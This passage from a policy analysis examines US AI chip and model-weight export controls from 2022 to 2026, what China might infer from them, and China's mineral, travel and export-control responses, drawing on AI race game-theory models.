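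Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, and some analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model together and found a wider gap in cyber skills, as reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most capable American models produced the most serious kind of attack in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 produced it in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. The tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills, and the institutes did not convert the results into months.

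The American lead has probably shrunk somewhat. The British institute estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched one proprietary American model within 93 days but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a widely used index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

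BIS did not cite CAISI's work in the preamble to the H200 rule, although both belong to the Commerce Department. CAISI had not yet published an estimate of the lag in months, but its September results were available, and Lutnick had publicly praised them. Because those results compared finished models, they could have told BIS which side was ahead but not how much another million chips would help the side that was behind.

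### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By late 2026 a Chinese company could buy an H200 with a license, and could use even better chips by renting them abroad. BIS tried to restrict such rentals with the November 2026 rule that also removed ECCN 4E091. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, counted across all data centers that operate as a linked whole. By the White House's 2025 yardstick of 15,800 TPP per chip, that is

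12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Running at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in about four months.

The threshold is therefore far below what a Chinese company would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Officials who wanted to keep China a year behind could have allowed much more. In January 2025 BIS was willing to let each middle-group country have 66 times the threshold. But a low threshold makes sense for officials who want the largest possible lead, or who worry that a company could split a large training run among several data centers.

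If a data center that already has its chips exceeds the threshold by taking on more Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve some.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees, because they "do not pose the same national security threat." The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it may be hard to police, since the chips that run recommender systems can also train language models and an exporter can't easily check how a buyer uses them.

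BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said had a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

In the rule's summary and background, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the limit on remote access a "logical extension" of existing controls, reasoning that China could not freely buy these chips and so should not be able to rent them freely either. BIS also said that hostile countries with enough computing power might, among other things, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Neither argument depends on how far ahead the United States is. However, in the Select Committee on the CCP's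 *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar said the rule would help protect the American lead.

The rule came from outside the department that tests Chinese models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Treasury helps lead trade talks with China, and the two countries' presidents were about to meet, so the rule may have been partly a bargaining move. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's handling of chip diversion, which gave officials a domestic reason to look tough.

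The rule fits poorly with the H200 decision. The United States can cut off a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia but cannot take back chips NVIDIA has delivered to Shanghai. If control were the only concern, renting H200s would be safer than selling them, but the government collects 25% on the sales and nothing on the rentals.

### Which came first

| Decision | Estimate officials gave | Limit chosen | Competing motive |
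|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rule | No figure from Sullivan; China lacked equal substitutes | Chips at the level of NVIDIA's A100 | American chip sales |
| October 2023 chip rule | None in the stated purpose | Powerful chips, whatever their connection speed | Sales of chips built to fit the 2022 limit |
| January 2025 diffusion rule | Models six to 18 months ahead, from White House officials | Presumption of denial for China, allocations for many others | Acting before the administration left office |
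| April 2025 H20 restriction | None in the reason NVIDIA reported | License for the H20 and its equivalents | NVIDIA's and AMD's revenue |
| July 2025 H20 reversal | In June, at most 200,000 Huawei chips that year (Kessler) and models three to six months apart (Sacks) | H20 sales allowed | Lobbying and 15% of sales |
| December 2025 H200 decision | Huawei's system equal to NVIDIA's, and a few million chips in 2026, from Bloomberg's unnamed source | Less than 21,000 TPP | Lobbying, 25% of sales, relations with Xi |
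| November 2026 remote-access rule | Risk of diversion, not a lead, in BIS's summary | 12,000,000 TPP of remote computing | Talks with China, pressure from Congress |

The H200 decision is the only one of these seven for which anyone with knowledge of the deliberations says that an estimate of China's capabilities came first and influenced the result. In January 2025, Biden officials cited their estimate of the lead to defend a rule they had already written. Kessler's and Sacks's figures preceded the H20 reversal, but Kessler's were a reason against it. Officials publicly justified the other four decisions by citing military use, loopholes or diversion.

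Officials also had classified estimates, which may have mattered more than the public ones. The 2022 and 2023 rules could reasonably omit a figure, since officials who want the largest possible lead don't need one. They mainly have to watch for substitutes, and the H200 decision was about a substitute. It is significant that this estimate led officials to loosen a control, because an estimate in months gives officials who want the largest possible lead little reason to do anything new.

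The 2025 policy is harder to defend this way. Between April and December, the administration went from stopping H20 sales to allowing sales of a chip more than six times as powerful. Huawei's best chip throughout was the 910C. The estimate of its future output rose, but officials never published the evidence, and they had allowed H20 sales again before anyone reported the higher figure.

BIS had tied a control to a measurement before, with the moving threshold in ECCN 4E091. The H200 rule has no such mechanism, so BIS does not have to reconsider the limit when there is a new CAISI result or a new count of Huawei's chips.

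## Whether controls change what a rival believes and does

American officials rarely changed a chip control because their estimate of the American lead had changed. A rival who knew that would learn little about American models from a new control. But Chinese analysts can't observe the deliberations, so when they see a rule or an order, they have to guess what prompted it.

### What a rival can infer

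A control is evidence of a dangerous model only if officials are more likely to impose it when they have such a model than when they don't. Suppose, using an invented figure, that Chinese analysts are 30% confident that the United States holds an unusually dangerous model, and then learn of a new American control.

| What the analysts see | Chance of it if the model exists | Chance of it if not | Confidence afterwards |
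|---|---|---|---|
| A public threshold that applies either way | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| An order of a kind officials rarely issue without good cause | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| An order at a time when politics makes orders common | 80% | 40% | 46% |

The 84% comes from Bayes' rule:

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 84%

An order's strength as evidence that the model exists depends on the ratio between the two chances. The rare order is 12 times as likely if the model exists as if it does not, while the political order is only twice as likely.

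A government whose restrictions closely follow its test results also reveals something about those results when it imposes no restrictions. If officials issue orders only for good cause and issue none, the analysts' confidence should fall from 30% to about 15%.

The 2025 weight control belongs in the first row of the table because its threshold applied whether or not a model was dangerous. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is harder to classify. Officials issued it a day after a security report, which suggests they had good cause, but the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is a possible political explanation.

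Chinese analysts probably learned little about the model from the order, because Anthropic had announced in April that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous for a wide release. Analysts who were already 90% confident would have become 99% confident under the assumptions in the second row and 95% confident under those in the third. Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that models like Mythos had worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. It attributed this to the models' capabilities, not to the order.

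Analysts use export controls to infer a government's motives as well as a model's capabilities, and the same control can be strong evidence of one but weak evidence of the other. A ban on selling chips to China gives them a good deal of evidence about American intentions toward China but almost none about any particular model. The June order applied to every foreign country, so it was poor evidence of a plan to contain China.

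### Information in models of a race

Suppose a control does reveal something about American capabilities. Whether that makes a race more dangerous is a question that game theorists have studied.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

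They look for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. In the top row, teams that know nothing gain so little from cutting corners that they take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. If everyone knows everything, even a strong leader cuts corners when the other team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. However, the bottom row shows that openness can be safer than private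 knowledge when enmity and μ are low.

Their assumption that the highest score always wins is unrealistic. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it for a race between two states. In their model, the chance that a state wins is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference in the two states' scores and *m* is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

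When decisiveness is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both states are careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted example, the threshold is *m* = 6. Below that, public knowledge helps on balance, because states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart. As in the earlier model, it is never safer for states to learn their own capabilities than to know nothing.

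Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with three historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

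The missile case was chosen to illustrate a theory, so it can't test that theory, but it is a useful warning about vague controls. The Americans raced because they couldn't count their rival's weapons and overestimated the rival. If a government sends a letter restricting a model for national security reasons it doesn't explain, foreign analysts could similarly assume the worst.

### A government that knows only its own companies

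Someone could cite both models against requiring companies to report their results to the government in confidence. Such reporting might seem to take a government from knowing nothing to knowing its own capability, and that change is not an improvement in either model.

Applying these two models directly to company reports to the government would be a mistake, because the players in them build the technology themselves and decide how safe to make it. In the United States, companies make those decisions, and they know a good deal about their AI systems before they report anything. Their reports inform a government that can restrict or help them, and neither model includes such a regulator.

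The models also leave out the possibility that a player learns how dangerous the technology is. Players know from the start how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, and the only uncertainty is about who is ahead. But much of what officials learn from a test for biological or cyber risks is about the danger, and this could lead them to insist on more precautions.

The three cases also don't match what each side actually knows about the other. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and measure it, whereas Chinese analysts can't examine an American model that its developer has not released. Both papers assume the two sides are equally well informed. They also treat capabilities as given, so they can't account for a chip control that slows the rival down.

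The race models are more useful for judging leaks. If Chinese analysts can work out from an order what an American model can do, knowledge of capabilities in the race becomes slightly less private and more public. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this is good if the United States is far ahead and bad if it is barely ahead and a small lead is decisive. CAISI estimates a lead of six to eight months, but this doesn't settle which case applies because nobody knows how much advantage such a lead gives.

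A control that works as intended and leaves China further behind may still increase risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing one holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by Stafford and others finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

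People in a laboratory also take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The maximum risk differed across three groups, but players' choices followed the state of the race rather than the risk. Governments have more time and more advisers than these players had, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that news of a danger will slow a race by itself.

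*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states deciding whether to race for superintelligence or pause. States that are sure superintelligence is possible race harder, while moderate doubt makes a mutual pause easier to sustain because neither side is certain that racing could succeed. A dramatic export control order can remove some of that doubt, but a developer's own announcement can do so just as well.

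### Mineral controls

China's behavior is better evidence than any of these models. Its strongest leverage against American technology controls is its hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. It is also the main producer of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need.

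One Chinese mineral ban looks very much like a response to US chip controls. On December 2, 2024, BIS announced new controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). The next day, China generally prohibited sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had required licenses for gallium and germanium since 2023, so it could act quickly.

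China doesn't seem to have answered the diffusion rule with a mineral control. On January 2, 2025, its Commerce Ministry proposed export restrictions on technology for extracting gallium and making battery materials, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, but that was eleven days before BIS released the rule. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, treats the battery restrictions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies. Protecting that lead would be reason enough to restrict them, and American officials have often given the same reason for their own controls.

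China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world and before the US government told NVIDIA that it needed licenses to sell the H20 chip to China. The tariffs explain the timing much better than AI does.

China announced its broadest controls on October 9, 2025. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese production technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The timeline in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the Chinese trade scholar Cui, starts with that rule. A Commerce Ministry spokesman presented the Chinese controls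 as a response to the BIS rule and to the risk of diversion, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

Officials had probably prepared much of the package in advance, since ten days was little time to write six announcements and Chinese regulations already contained the power over foreign-made goods that the ministry used. The American rule may have determined when the package came out, and Washington had shown years earlier how a country could control goods made abroad.

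On June 22, 2026, ten days after the order on Anthropic's models, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities and barred its government from buying products made by 46 American defense and other companies. These measures probably had little to do with the order, since their targets fit a dispute over military suppliers far better than one over Claude. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names drone makers and defense contractors among the ten. CISTEC, a Japanese research center on trade controls, discusses both measures alongside a Pentagon list of June 8 that labeled Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies, and notes that China's Foreign Ministry promised a response the day after the list came out.

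Such coincidences are common when both governments act so often. If China announced eight notable trade measures a year on random dates, about one ten-day period in five would contain at least one.

The ministry's own explanations of its measures are more useful than their dates. China usually says so when it wants Washington to recognize a measure as retaliation. On August 5, 2026, it announced five measures in response to specific American actions, including American bans on foreign drones, routers and robots, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). The five measures included retaliation against seven American companies and China's first national-security investigation of foreign trade. The ministry did not present any of its mineral controls as a reply to the weight control.

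In November 2026, China had an easy opportunity to retaliate against an American chip rule and did not take it. After a summit between Trump and Xi in 2025, China had suspended its October rare earth controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Commerce Ministry's notice, *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), set the suspension of the ban to end on November 27, 2026. On November 17, the ministry threatened countermeasures against the American rule on remote access to chips. It could have carried out the threat by letting the suspension expire ten days later. Instead, it extended the suspension on November 24, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

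The extension lasts only until January 27, 2027, and sales to American military users remain illegal. China had also extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by two months, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), so it kept both threats available for the next round of talks. China may still retaliate, but the state of the wider negotiations influences how it responds to a chip control.

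### Spending on chips

China began trying to make its own chips well before the United States introduced its AI chip controls in 2022 and 2023. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014. It added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019, after the United States blacklisted Huawei, and a third of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, after the AI chip controls.

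The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The AI chip controls may account for some of the faster growth, but chip factories were also becoming more expensive, and these funds are only part of what the state spends. On these figures, the controls at most accelerated a program that was already growing quickly.

Their effect on buyers is probably larger. When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, David Sacks soon complained that China was rejecting it. If China had only wanted the best available chips, it would have bought as many as it could. Its reluctance suggests that it highly values independence, perhaps because of the earlier bans. A customer whose supplier has cut it off once has good reason to keep paying for an alternative, even an inferior one, after the controls are loosened.

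### Researchers and technology

China has also restricted the movement of its own AI researchers. In March 2025, two months after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model drew the world's attention to Chinese AI, China advised AI executives against traveling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives the reported reasons: researchers might leak technical information, American companies might acquire valuable intellectual property, and the United States might detain executives as leverage.

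By May 2026, some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported this more than two weeks before the June order, so the order can't have caused the requirement. The article also noted that Beijing had used travel restrictions for years. In September, China imposed exit bans on people it considered a danger to its "industrial or technological security," according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It also began to require travel approval for the spouses and children of some executives.

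Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, had made officials more worried about losing technology and talent, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarizing a Bloomberg report. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal. These measures resemble the American rule on deemed exports because both governments worry that people will take knowledge to other countries. A government with valuable technology and a rival eager to buy it would have reason to adopt them even if the United States had no export controls.

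On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. This is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American control on model weights. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The proposal would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

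The draft looks much like the diffusion rule that BIS issued in January 2025. Both cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not using one through an API, website or app, and both exclude technology that is already public.

The two size limits would cover different models, however, because China counts parameters and BIS counted training operations. A mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train. That is less than a twentieth of the American threshold, but the model would meet China's 2-trillion-parameter threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses all of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the American threshold. It would have only half the parameters that China specifies, though China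 could still restrict it for its capabilities.

The draft has several plausible causes. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that it could be seen as a response to Western restrictions on AI and other key technologies. The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministry had revised the same list in 2023 and 2025. It also justified the AI controls by citing systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own, a danger that BIS might have described in much the same way.

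The timing points to the events of summer 2026 more than to the diffusion rule. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July, Chinese regulators discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether to limit foreign downloads of model weights. This was weeks after the order on Anthropic's models, which officials may well have taken as a precedent. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month, and the regulators were also asking how to stop Western companies from buying Chinese start-ups. China had only just acquired models worth protecting, so it would have started to consider controls at about this time anyway.

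### Open weights

Chinese companies published the weights of more and better models in the year and a half after January 2025, when the American diffusion rule introduced controls on weights. If the controls had pushed China toward secrecy, these companies should have become less willing to publish. The rule can't have started the practice either, because DeepSeek and Alibaba began publishing weights in 2023, before any government controlled them.

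Commercial motives better explain why Chinese companies publish their weights. Publishing helps a company with few chips win users, since customers supply their own computing power. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* credits the practice with helping Chinese models spread abroad. US chip controls may have strengthened this motive, and so helped spread Chinese weights, by making it hard for Chinese companies to serve foreign customers from their own data centers.

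The October draft would allow this practice to continue under supervision. The Commerce Ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, and exporters had to begin registering certain transfers immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The companies and the officials evidently expect open releases to continue.

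### Chip controls and weight controls compared

China has responded substantially to chip controls, with a mineral ban announced a day after an American rule, threats of further countermeasures, and a lasting preference for domestic chips. It responded to the January 2025 control on model weights with half a sentence in a protest and, 21 months later, a draft control of much the same kind.

The comparison is imperfect because the diffusion rule controlled chips and weights together, and BIS announced within four months that it would withdraw the rule. China had little time to respond and could not respond to only one half of the rule. Chip controls have also lasted longer than weight controls and cost Chinese companies far more.

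Even so, we would expect this difference if China retaliates mainly when a control hurts it. If China took every control as a sign of a secret breakthrough, it should have reacted at least as strongly to a control on models as to one on chips. The June 2026 order should have alarmed it most, because that order named a model that American officials considered dangerous. But China's public response to the order was slight, and its companies were already trying to match Mythos.

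A faster secret program would not show up in this comparison. Chinese leaders could have reacted to the order by giving a laboratory more chips or moving its best work into a military institute, and outsiders might not find out for years.

### Designs that might weaken the link

If a rival may learn too much from a control, or assume the worst, officials could make controls depend less visibly on secret information by publishing fixed criteria in advance and applying them to every model. A compute threshold works well because a rival learns only that a model is large, as the first row of the table shows.

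Because a threshold does not test for dangerous capabilities, it reveals nothing to rivals but is also a poor guide to danger. A published test of those capabilities would be more accurate and far more revealing. Suppose 95% of dangerous models fail the test and only 2% of others do. A rival who thought a model had a 30% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate to 95% on learning that it failed. Officials who want controls to follow capabilities more closely have to accept that rivals will learn more from the controls.

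A uniform delay would avoid part of this problem. The government could keep every new frontier model from foreign users for, say, 30 days while it ran its tests, so the delay would reveal nothing. But developers of harmless models would lose a month of foreign sales each time, and an extension beyond 30 days would reveal as much as an order does now.

Another option is to separate CAISI's testers from the BIS staff who issue licenses. In American aviation, pilots have since 1976 reported safety problems to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. A similar barrier might make AI developers more candid. It would also make a new license requirement weaker evidence of a bad test result.

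But only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas aviation has many thousands of pilots, so removing a company's name would hide very little. A strict barrier would also keep an alarming result from the officials who could act on it. Congress would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and rivals would watch for its use. Suppose officials invoked the exception for 30% of dangerous models and 1% of others. A rival that had put the chance that a model was dangerous at 30% would raise it to 93% after seeing the exception used. Beijing would also have to trust Washington's claim that the barrier existed.

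The United States could instead tell China why it was imposing a control. In September 2026, the two governments set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It isn't meant for explaining export controls, but American officials could use it to say that an order concerned a flaw in a model's safeguards and was not aimed at China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, gives a reason to think such messages could help. When the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm in the model would rather stop if its rivals stop too, but firms that can't observe each other well end up waiting for someone else to go first. Reliable news that one side had withdrawn a dangerous AI model might shorten the wait.

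A government seeking an advantage would send the same reassuring message as one worried only about safety, so China would have little reason to believe it. If the message were detailed enough to be useful, Chinese developers might also learn from it what their own models could soon do. The United States could make the message more credible by letting Chinese specialists test the model and its repaired safeguards, but that would give them access to the capabilities the order was meant to restrict.
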